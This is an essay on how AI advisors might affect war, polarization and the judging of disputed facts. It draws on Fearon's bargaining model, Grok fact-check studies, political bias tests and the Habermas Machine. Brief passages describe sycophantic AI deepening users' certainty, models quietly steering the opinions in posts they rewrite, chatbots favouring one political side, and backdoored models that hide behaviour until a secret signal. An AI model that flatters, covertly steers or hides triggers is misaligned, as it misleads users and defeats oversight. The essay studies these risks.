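Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution ran a wargame that put players on the brink of nuclear war and gave them a cyber weapon to use against the enemy's nuclear command system. The players were told that its effects were uncertain, but they routinely overestimated it, which made them more likely to attack the enemy's nuclear arsenal. The effect was strongest among players who knew little about nuclear strategy. Overconfidence in a new weapon can also make war look less damaging. If A and B came to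 expect losses of 2 each from fighting instead of 10, the range of possible deals would shrink from 20 to 4, and a disagreement of 5 points about the odds would be enough to prevent a deal.

Governments that rely on different models may also get more or less aggressive advice without intending to. *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, tested models on 400 scenarios and found that some widely used ones leaned toward escalation much more than others. However, it measured how the models answered questions, and officials may ignore such answers.

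In the closest experiments on people, which were about private quarrels, a flattering AI made people surer that they were right and less willing to make up. Cheng, Lee and colleagues noted in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), an earlier version of that study, that the flattering AI also mentioned the other person less often, which may be part of the reason.

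A quarrel between flatmates is very different from a war, and a government has staff who can argue with its advisors. Nobody appears to have tested whether rival groups find it harder to reach a deal when they have different AI advisors.

### What good advisors could and could not fix

Ben Goldhaber makes the hopeful case in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*. He imagines that every government consults AI advisors that use reliable methods and can trust one another's reasoning. Leaders in a dangerous race to build ever more powerful AI would then all see the same risks, know that their rivals saw them too, and be able to agree to stop. He lists several ways this could fail, including that the advisors might entrench what each user already believes or that their makers might bias them. He also thinks that anyone who built such advisors to reach a chosen conclusion would destroy the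 trust that made them useful.

Fearon explains that governments disagree about the odds of winning a war because of wishful thinking, because wars are so complicated that capable analysts reach different conclusions, or because each side has secrets. His account suggests that advisors with good shared methods should help with the wishful thinking and the complexity, but they can't share their governments' secrets.

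Secrets mattered a great deal when Japan attacked Russia in 1904. Russian leaders had been almost certain they would win a war, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it struck at once. Japan had excellent intelligence on the Russian forces nearby and knew how much its own army had improved. Sharing what it knew might have won Japan the concessions it wanted, but the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and explaining the war plan would have ruined it. An AI advisor in St Petersburg would have lacked this information too. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests that AI could create such gaps in information but also offer new ways to close them. For example, an AI inspector that both sides trusted might confirm a claim about an army without revealing the plan.

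Governments also bluff, so their rivals discount honest warnings. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military action against Serbia. Germany's secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and Russian warnings did little to change German minds.

Even governments that agree about the odds can end up at war. Suppose A and B both accept that A has a 55% chance of winning, but A doesn't know whether a war would cost B 10 or 30. B would give up as much as 65 of the 100 at stake in the first case and 85 in the second. A can safely demand 65. If it demands 85, it gets either 85 or a war worth 45 to it, which is better on average than 65 if A thinks B more likely than not faces the higher cost. An advisor that assured A that B would give in to the higher demand would make war more likely, however good its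 military forecasts were.

Better information about a government's own interests should usually make peace more likely. *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (Sorokin and Winter, 2026) models a standoff in which each side decides how long to hold out while the risk of disaster grows. Peace becomes more likely when both sides get a more accurate idea of what winning would be worth to them, because a side that learns it has little to gain gives in sooner, and the standoff ends as soon as either side gives in. A small improvement in only one side's information also helps if the two sides start out equal, but it can make disaster more likely if they start out unequal. It may therefore matter which governments get good advisors first.

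A forecast that everyone believes can cause a war. Suppose both governments know that A's chance of winning will rise from 55% this year to 90% next year. A could then demand the whole territory, and B's best option would be to hand it over. B may therefore prefer to fight now, unless A can make a binding promise to hold back once it is stronger. Fearon calls this a commitment problem and points out that such a war happens partly because the two sides agree about their relative strength.

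*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the argument to superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly every mental task. The first country to build it might become strong enough to break any promise it had made, so its rivals would have a reason to attack before it did. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) also argues that fear of a rival's lead could tempt governments to sabotage or bomb the rival's data centres. The LessWrong post predicts that more openness about AI capabilities would reduce the danger overall, though a country might become more alarmed if it learned how far ahead its rival was.

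Past wars may never show how much advice matters. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether any particular war breaks out is close to random. Fearon also sets aside leaders who gain from a war while other people bear the losses. Such leaders need willing followers. The organizers of the Rwandan genocide used the radio station RTLM to help recruit them, and an AI advisor that a whole group trusted could also help.

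### When the dispute is about values

Forecasts can't settle what two sides ought to want. In Fearon's model, conflicting goals alone don't cause war, because A and B want opposite things and can still divide the territory. Some disputes seem impossible to divide, and Fearon mentions abortion and who should take a throne. But he notes that rivals could in principle take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families have done to share out construction contracts. When rivals refuse, he suspects that the obstacle is usually domestic politics. Powell (2006) argues that these disputes are really commitment problems, since drawing lots over a throne would work if someone could make the loser respect the result.

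Values can still make war more likely by raising the stakes. Suppose A and B come to see the territory as sacred and value it at 200 each, while a war still costs each side 10. The range of acceptable splits then shrinks from 20% of the territory's value to 10%, and a disagreement of more than 10 points about the odds of winning would prevent a deal. Sorokin and Winter also find that higher stakes make peace less likely. An advisor could have this effect without saying anything false, by presenting every local dispute as a threat to the group's way of life.

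People who disagree about values rather than facts can look for rules for living together without deciding who is right. The treaties that limited the religious wars did this by fixing who could worship where and leaving the dispute over the mass unresolved. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues suggest in *Societal and technological progress* (2025) that this is how diverse societies normally hold together. People accept a judge's ruling they dislike because they think the process was valid, because the state would force them to comply, or because they have always done so.

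### Beliefs that stop changing

Rival groups might avoid war and still never agree again. This worry is usually called epistemic lock-in, meaning that a group's beliefs no longer respond to evidence because the tools it uses to judge evidence protect those beliefs.

The most vivid version is *A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In* (2025), a short piece that its author, Ozzie Gooen, labels speculative fiction. In Gooen's scenario, by 2028 Donald Trump's supporters mostly rely on an AI called DR-MAGA and the far left on DR-JUSTICE. The most accurate system is slow, expensive and off-putting, and few people besides some academics and hedge funds use it. People give their AIs money to bet against one another, and at first the accurate system wins.

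Its rivals then learn to agree with it about precise facts that will soon come to light, and to build their worldviews around claims that nobody can test, so a bet can no longer discredit them. They compete for people who have not yet chosen a side, because the undecided are easier to win over than committed believers. Eventually almost everyone permanently follows one AI or another.

Gooen's story ends with the AIs trading resources on behalf of their followers instead of fighting. Fearon's model helps explain why that is plausible. The odds of winning a war that could start next month are close to the kind of fact that Gooen's AIs agree on, so groups with incompatible worldviews could still strike bargains. Forecasts of who will be stronger in thirty years are much harder to test, and disagreement about them could be dangerous.

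Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024) gives reasons why early choices might last. People will probably use AI assistants to filter what they read, partly to protect themselves from manipulation. Some may ask the assistant to block arguments for views they find repulsive, including correct ones, and some communities may press their members to do so. Trust also takes years to earn, so the first advisors to gain a good reputation could keep their lead over better ones. Groups that believed false things used to lose influence as a result, but if AI made all of a group's practical decisions well, its members could believe almost anything without that happening.

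Forethought, a research group, concludes that people on all sides of many disputes might now agree in advance to take the results of AI methods seriously, because nobody yet knows which side those methods will favour. This chance may disappear once the answers are in, since whoever dislikes them will have a reason to call the method unreliable.

Neither Gooen nor Forethought offers data, and the evidence from experiments is mixed. People chose AI systems along party lines even when researchers paid them for accurate answers, which fits Gooen's unpopular truth-teller. In another experiment, conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories for at least two months, even though the believers had often held those theories firmly. But they had agreed to talk to it, and a filtering assistant might have prevented the conversation. Divisions can also last a long time without AI. For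 centuries, many German regions kept the faith that the peace of 1648 assigned to them, with the help of catechisms, schools and rulers.

### One advisor for everyone

If everyone used the same advisor, they could all come to share its mistakes and values. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this with one AI that learns from its users while they learn from it. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot she suspects the local reservoir is running dry. Feedback from conversations like hers makes the chatbot slightly more likely to say the same. When it does, she takes this as independent confirmation and becomes more confident, although the chatbot is partly repeating her own opinion. The chatbot then learns from her greater confidence.

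In the model, the whole group becomes confident of something false if:

number of users × weight the AI gives each user × weight each user gives the AI > 1

A weight of 1 means taking the other's confidence at face value, and 0 means ignoring it. With 100 users and weights of 0.1, the group is exactly at the threshold. With weights of 0.2, the product is 4, well past the threshold.

Splitting the users among rival advisors would not help much. A group of a million would pass the threshold with weights just above 0.001, so each group could become certain of its own mistake. But Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each voice less weight as a group grows. Their model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns from sources other than its users, both of which should pull a group back toward the truth.

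They also ran a simulation in which a small language model played both 100 users and the authority those users consulted. Opinions on the legacy of the Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg started in two camps and were tightly clustered after 200 rounds. This is to be expected, since the researchers set how much the simulated users trusted the authority. In records of real conversations with GPT models, the range of ideas in users' messages dropped suddenly after some new versions came out and stayed lower, though in other cases it grew. This evidence is harder to interpret, because a change in who was using the chatbot, or for what, could have the same effect without anyone changing their beliefs.

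### The case for keeping advisors different

Leibo, who works at Google DeepMind, and his colleagues don't think society should aim for agreement. They borrow an image from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing together "a very large, elaborate, polychrome quilt". They doubt that rational people with enough time and information would end up with the same values, which they argue much thinking about AI safety assumes. They worry that an AI built on this assumption would provoke resistance and weaken the institutions that let people live together.

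They want AI systems that take their setting into account, that communities can adapt within limits set by the wider society, and that keep adjusting to feedback. Users, app developers, platforms and regulators would share control. A Buddhist monastery and a trade union could each have an advisor that followed that community's norms.

R Street Institute's *AI Safety Requires Pluralism, Not a Single Moral Operating System* argues that if every AI worked from the same assumptions, one flaw could spread through billions of systems, whereas different designs would limit the spread. Its examples of different designs are Magisterium AI, a Catholic advisor, and Rebbe.io, a Jewish one that discusses dietary law in great detail but refuses to recommend a kosher restaurant. The think tank wants the law to control what AI systems do and leave them free to express different moral views. Today's models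 may be too similar to offer much of this protection, though, since 19 leading models agreed with one another on more than nine in ten questions about Swiss politics.

Diverse AIs will restrain each other only under certain conditions. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, Millidge argues that competition can preserve variety and reward cooperation, much as many species of plankton coexist in the same sea. But the competitors need roughly equal power, gains from trade, and a memory of who has cheated. He warns that AIs with a single fixed goal would have less to trade than people, who want many things. An AI stronger than all the others combined would have no reason to cooperate.

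Leibo and his colleagues' argument conflicts most with Fearon's on questions of fact. They accept that better information can settle some disputes, but they don't assume that people will converge even on factual questions, because communities also differ in what they accept as evidence. A and B went to war because they disagreed about the odds of victory. If they had agreed on the odds, they would have made a deal, however different their values were. Advisors with different values are much less dangerous to peace if they still give the same answer to questions like who is likely to win.

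## Who would judge between AI advisors that disagree?

If two governments' AI advisors give them different odds of winning a war, neither government can settle the disagreement by asking its own advisor again. In the age of print, licensing offices and peer review eventually came to judge between rival claims. The candidates for judging between AI advisors so far are other chatbots, AI mediators, governments and the people who test AI systems for bias. Some researchers think rival advisors would need no judge, because honest ones would agree on the facts and slanted ones would expose each other.

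### Asking a chatbot to settle the argument

On X, anyone can reply to a post with "@grok is this true?" and usually get a public answer within seconds. *@Grok Is This True?* counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests to Grok and a rival bot from Perplexity between February and September 2025. In the conversations collected for *@GrokSet* (2026), users often treated Grok as an "authoritative arbiter" on bitterly disputed subjects such as vaccine safety, the war in Ukraine and Nigerian politics.

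Grok and Perplexity already have different audiences. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans, and people who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. On posts that both bots rated, they gave the same rating 52.6% of the time, and 13.6% of the time one rated the post true and the other rated it false.

Human fact-checkers also disagree often. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok matched a professional fact-checker 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the professionals matched one another 64.0% of the time. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites a later version of the study with 188 posts, in which Grok matched a professional 57.9% of the time and the professionals matched one another 59.3% of the time, making Grok about as reliable by this measure as another fact-checker.

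Grok can also tell people that a post is accurate, while Community Notes, X's system of volunteer corrections, can display only notes that call a post misleading. Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026. When Grok gave a clear verdict, it rated 51.4% of the posts true, so people doubted accurate posts about as often as false ones. Volunteers wrote 2,981 notes confirming that a questioned post was accurate, but X showed none of them under the posts. Only 3.3% of the questioned posts had a visible note of any kind, and Grok gave about thirty answers for every post that had one.

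But only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, and most of the rest mentioned unnamed reports or searches. A reader who distrusts Grok has no way to check those answers. Few people see the answers, either, according to *Asking Grok* (2026), which covers 169,137 exchanges.

People seem to take corrections from a bot more calmly than from each other. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (2026) compared corrections on five heated topics and found that those made through Grok drew no personal attacks, while people who corrected others directly often got insults. Part of the difference may be that users who turn to Grok are more polite. Hegemann (2025), in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement*, found that AI fact-checks can do more than traditional ones to keep Republicans from engaging with political misinformation.

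The bot's name matters, though. *@Grok Is This True?* reports an experiment with 1,592 Americans in which AI fact-checks made beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do. Republicans and Democrats reacted differently when they learned that a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they learned that it came from Perplexity. Grok's link to Elon Musk may make it a worse judge than its accuracy would suggest.

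### Do chatbots favour one side of a debate?

A referee also has to be impartial. Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues tested this in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026), using nearly 150,000 conversations with four open-weight models from the Qwen and Llama families. They also replayed 5,376 debates from Debate.org, a site where two people argue opposite sides and readers vote. When a model saw both sides of a debate, it preferred left-wing debaters in 61% of the comparisons that involved them, and right-wing debaters in 33%. The human voters were much more even-handed.

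The left-wing debaters may have argued better, or the models may just have agreed with their positions. To separate these explanations, Elbouanani and colleagues had AI models play users of every political leaning and made each kind of user defend both sides. For example, a left-wing user might oppose a tax rise because it burdens workers, and a right-wing user because the state is overreaching. The models were still 13.6 percentage points more likely to accept an argument from a left-wing user than from a right-wing one.

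This is good evidence that the models do more than back the positions they already hold. It is weaker evidence that they respond to who is speaking, because the two users gave different reasons for the same position. A model may have been swayed more by the argument about the burden on workers than by the one about state overreach.

The bias is easy to change. The researchers retrained one copy of a small Qwen model on 52,304 Wikipedia articles and another on Grokipedia's versions of the same articles. The Wikipedia copy gave left-wing users a 13.1-point advantage, while the Grokipedia copy gave right-wing users a 1.2-point advantage. In a larger model, the left-wing advantage fell from 8.6 points to 0.1. The researchers did not test Grok or any other leading commercial chatbot. But if those models behave similarly, the company that owns an AI judge can decide which side's arguments it favors,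 and neither debater would see it happen.

### AI as a mediator

A mediator helps people find something they can all accept, without ruling on who is right. The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works.

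Suppose five people disagree about whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each writes a short opinion. One language model drafts perhaps 32 possible group statements. Another predicts how each of the five would rank the drafts, based on what that person wrote. The system counts the predicted rankings like ballots and shows the group the winner. The five then criticize it, and the system uses their criticisms to write new drafts.

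The machine counts rankings instead of adding up scores because people can exaggerate. Suppose two members of a group of three rate statement A at 6 out of 10 and statement B at 4, while the third gives A 0 and B 10. B wins on total score, 18 to 12, but A wins two to one if the machine only counts which statement each person prefers.

In the main experiments, published in *Science* as *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), the 5,734 participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer and less biased. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, they chose the AI's statement in 56% of cases, modestly more than the 50% expected by chance. But the AI took seconds, while the human mediators took minutes. Groups disagreed less after AI mediation, but not after discussion without a mediator.

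Later work raises doubts about using such a machine as a neutral judge. Tessler and colleagues report that its first statements represented majorities and minorities roughly in proportion to their size, but that its revised ones gave minorities too much weight. A designer can also choose a counting rule that protects whoever is least satisfied, and although either rule may be fair, somebody has to choose between them. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes a deeper objection from the critic Volpe, who argues that Habermas himself did not think discussion should aim at consensus.

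A mediator can also add its own opinions to other people's words. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), researchers asked models to improve social media posts without changing their meaning. Google's Gemma 3 made posts more favourable to the cause under discussion, such as feminism, on every topic except atheism. The opinions a model expressed when asked directly partly predicted the direction in which it shifted posts (a correlation of 0.41).

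AI mediators may also help in personal disputes. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, found that an AI reduced negative emotion significantly more than novice human mediators did, though professional mediators would have been a harder test. The AI also suggested more trade-offs, but the evidence that it led to better deals for both sides was weak.

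Like the peace treaties of the seventeenth century, mediation suits disputes about values. It is less useful for disputes about facts, because everyone in a group can agree to a statement that is false.

### Governments

In the *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (White House, 2025), President Trump told federal agencies to buy only models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, with exceptions for national security systems. In December 2025 the White House budget office published guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (OMB, 2025), which does not bind agencies that use a model under a free open-source licence. The Department of Energy (2026) has since told its staff how to write the principles into contracts.

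Free Systems' *Don’t Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, a post by the political scientist Andrew Hall, quotes the order's key rule. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. A chatbot that openly calls itself conservative could therefore comply.

Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* notes that the guidance bans no particular model and only requires sellers to provide information. The law firm still considers it the most significant federal regulation of AI so far, because the American government buys more than anyone else. Hickok (2026), writing for Lawfare, criticizes the guidance for letting companies evaluate themselves and for doing little about existing contracts.

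With so little outside checking, the order may not change much. Stricter enforcement would require officials to decide what counts as neutral, a problem that also troubled regulators under the Fairness Doctrine. Trump's order already listed ideologies to avoid, and his opponents are unlikely to accept that list as impartial.

Governments that control information more tightly, such as China's, go much further. In an interview with the career-advice group 80,000 Hours, the researcher Carl Shulman described how such control could also mislead the rulers. If a ruling party scored officials on loyalty and used AI to raise their scores, the officials who rose to the top would be those the AI had most thoroughly convinced. Shulman contrasts them with Mikhail Gorbachev, who rose to lead the Soviet Union while thinking much of its system was terrible.

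### Testing for neutrality

Private testers could judge AI advisors without having the power to ban anything. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all run their own tests of political bias. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* criticizes these tests for leaving out important details of their methods, not asking people to rate the answers, and looking for slant only between American liberals and conservatives.

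Outside auditors can ask the public to judge. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which Hall and two colleagues put 30 political questions to 24 models and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the answers. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models as leaning left. Both Republicans and Democrats saw a slant, though Republicans saw a stronger one. Instructing a model to be neutral made people see its answers as less biased and trust them more.

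A low score for perceived slant does not guarantee a good answer, since a refusal can have no slant at all. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* therefore looks for the answer that both sides approve of as much as possible. Its method first discards any answer if another would please one side more without pleasing the other less, then picks the remaining answer with the smallest gap in approval between the sides. The table shows average approval across 20 disputes, including abortion and gun control, on a scale from 0 to 1.

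| Answer | Approval on the more conservative side | Approval on the more liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative case | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal case | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, one paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, normal answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, normal answer | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok, normal answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Grok's normal answers were almost perfectly even, but both sides preferred the two-paragraph answers. Each side's approval of those was less than 10% lower than its approval of answers that took its own side, so a company that offered them might not lose many customers. The drop was much larger on some subjects, at 26% for conservatives on abortion and 14% for liberals on moving police funding to social services. One participant complained about a balanced answer on school vouchers because there were "not two sides of this coin".

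This standard works best for disputes about values, so the researchers chose 20 issues of that kind. Both sides can approve of an answer that is wrong or too vague to offend anyone. The researchers suspect that opposing sides would catch each other's errors but have not tested this. Hall similarly argues that some facts matter more than whether people think an answer is neutral.

### Would honest advisors agree anyway?

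Shulman thinks rival groups could end up with the same facts without agreeing on a judge. In his scenario, computer scientists on the left and the right each train a model to predict what happens in the world, then use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to find out what it actually believes. Because both models learned from the same reality, they should give the same answers. He compares this with scientists of many religions who all accept that dinosaurs lived millions of years ago, despite their conflicting creation stories. The agreement would impress people who could not follow the technical details, because groups that distrust each other would have reached it separately.

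Shulman gives several reasons why people might listen. Anyone could check what honest AIs report, so lying about it would be as easy to expose as an arithmetic error. People also want to think of themselves as well informed, and even the Soviet party newspaper was named *Pravda*, or "truth". He also thinks that not everyone has to be persuaded, because politicians would have a strong reason to pay attention if 5% of voters switched parties because of such advice.

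An advisor from one's own side would be especially useful when the news is unwelcome. Shulman gives the example of a version of Grok telling conservatives who distrust vaccines that COVID-19 is disproportionately killing conservatives, a fact they might dismiss as propaganda if it came from ChatGPT.

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, raised several objections. Even a very clever AI may be unable to answer some social questions without experiments that nobody can run. People have always believed strange things and may not trust an AI even if it has an excellent record. Politics is also about power, so a party could ask its honest advisor how to slow a vaccine that would help its opponents win. And people can already try harder to be accurate, but often they don't want to.

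Shulman replied that some people already forecast much better than others, so better answers must be possible. Leaders want policies that work and can have people they trust check their AI, so they could benefit even if the public ignored it. He thinks parties that sabotage their opponents get away with it because voters blame the wrong people, and that honest advisors would help voters blame the right ones. This last answer is his weakest because it assumes that voters would ask the advisors.

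Shulman's best guess is that people will largely come to agree on facts, but he has doubts. People like news that supports their team, and he expects some to buy an AI that protects their faith or politics if it comes with a respectable excuse. AI would also make it easy to defend fringe beliefs that few experts will defend today. A model could also contain a backdoor, meaning that it behaves normally until it receives a secret signal, and nobody can yet reliably find backdoors.

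Today's leading chatbots offer some support for that guess, since they already agree on most facts and Grok has contradicted Musk. But they may agree because they learn from similar text. Shulman's argument depends on rival groups training and checking their own models, and the Grokipedia experiment showed that changing the training text can change how a model treats each side.

### Can biased advisors expose the truth?

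Advisors might not need to be honest in Shulman's sense. The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), studied what a listener can learn from advisors who want to influence him. In their model, the advisors can leave things out but cannot lie, because the listener can check whatever they tell him.

Suppose official records show how many jobs a tariff created, somewhere between 0 and 100,000. One advisor favours the tariff and the other opposes it. Both know the figure, and each can either show it or keep quiet. A trusting listener who hears nothing guesses the midpoint, 50,000. The table shows what listeners end up believing.

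| Listener | If the truth is 30,000 | If the truth is 70,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting, hears only the tariff's supporter | 50,000 | 70,000 |
| Trusting, hears only the tariff's opponent | 30,000 | 50,000 |
| Trusting, hears both | 30,000 | 70,000 |
| Distrusts silence, hears either one | 30,000 | 70,000 |

If the true figure is 30,000, the supporter keeps quiet and the opponent reveals it, because it makes the tariff look worse than the listener assumed. Whenever the listener is wrong, one of the two gains by correcting him, so he learns the truth without having to be clever.

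A listener who distrusts silence needs only one advisor to learn the figure. If the supporter keeps quiet, she assumes that the tariff created no jobs, since he would have shown her any higher figure. He would rather have her believe 30,000 than 0, so he shows the figure.

Suppose, though, that supporters of the tariff ask only an advisor that favors it, and opponents ask only one that opposes it. If everyone trusts what they are told, the two groups' estimates will differ by 20,000 jobs, whichever figure is true, even though neither advisor has lied. They could protect themselves by being suspicious of what their advisor leaves unsaid, but only if they knew which way it leaned and what evidence it should have, and someone whose chatbot quietly adapts to her politics may know neither.

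The method also fails when nobody can check the claim. There is no record of how many jobs there would have been without the tariff, so each advisor can offer whatever estimate suits it, and a listener who hears both learns only that they disagree.

Shulman proposes testing an AI's methods on questions with known answers and then trusting the same methods on harder ones. For example, researchers could train a model only on what people knew in 1900 and see whether it predicts quantum mechanics. But he admits that history has happened only once, so there are few independent tests of forecasts about wars or economies. A slanted advisor might also reason well only where someone could check.

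Competition also does little to reveal facts that all the advisors would rather hide. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition is generally not enough for uninformed listeners to learn the truth unless the advisors' interests are sufficiently opposed. A company with a conservative chatbot and one with a liberal chatbot would gladly expose each other's political errors, but neither has much reason to tell users that asking chatbots makes people overconfident.

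### A menu of viewpoints or a shared starting point

Hall thinks chatbots should ask people which viewpoint they want instead of guessing. In a post for Free Systems, he cites an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o so eager to agree with users that OpenAI quickly withdrew the update. He argues that a chatbot that guesses what people want to hear about politics will drift the same way, and that choices made openly would be easier to trust.

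He built a rough prototype on Google's Gemini that first gives a neutral answer and then offers others from declared viewpoints, such as libertarian or MAGA. He also suggests three ways a real chatbot could do it:

- It answers the question and then invites the user to read an analysis from a stated point of view.
- It shows answers from different points of view side by side.
- It asks the user to choose a viewpoint before any political conversation begins.

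The side-by-side version comes closest to what Milgrom and Roberts require, because everyone sees both cases. Choosing in advance is the riskiest, since it could give each group its own advisor, and Hall himself worries about echo chambers. But when people openly choose a viewpoint, they at least know which way their advisor leans and what kind of information it might leave out.

Törnberg and colleagues suggest training models on feedback pooled across users, so that no model learns mainly from its own partisan audience. Rival companies would have to cooperate to do this. Pooling could also hide disagreement, because a model trained to please the average person may give little room to minority views.

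Pooled feedback can shape the normal answer while a menu offers others. The menu should change which arguments and values get attention, but not the facts. The side-by-side version seems best for most political questions, since people mostly approved of balanced answers, though it would probably annoy people on subjects like abortion.

Under both ideas, someone still has to choose the starting point. Hall drew on the instructions that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI give their chatbots to write his neutral answers, so he adopted the companies' idea of neutrality. A commenter asked who had picked the app's five viewpoints and why social democrats and greens were missing. Hall suggests that political groups could help write the viewpoints that represent them, which seems fairer than leaving it to a company, but small groups might be left out.

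Shulman favours joint control of the most powerful systems. He points to the Federal Election Commission, which has members from both main American parties because neither would trust a referee from the other. For AI advisors, this would mean that auditors from rival camps inspect the same models and must agree before approving them. France's special courts under the Edict of Nantes similarly had both Catholic and Protestant judges. The drawback, as with Community Notes, is that either side can block a decision.

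Agreeing on a shared rule can take a long time. Tessler and colleagues describe how the United States took 20 years to change the way it allocates donated kidneys. The old formula counted time on the waiting list and the years of life a patient could expect to gain, and critics thought it unfair to older people and those in urgent need. After many rounds of public consultation, experts and patients settled on a formula with ten variables, which doctors and patient groups praised. AI mediators might speed up such consultations, but people would first have to agree on how the mediator should count their opinions.
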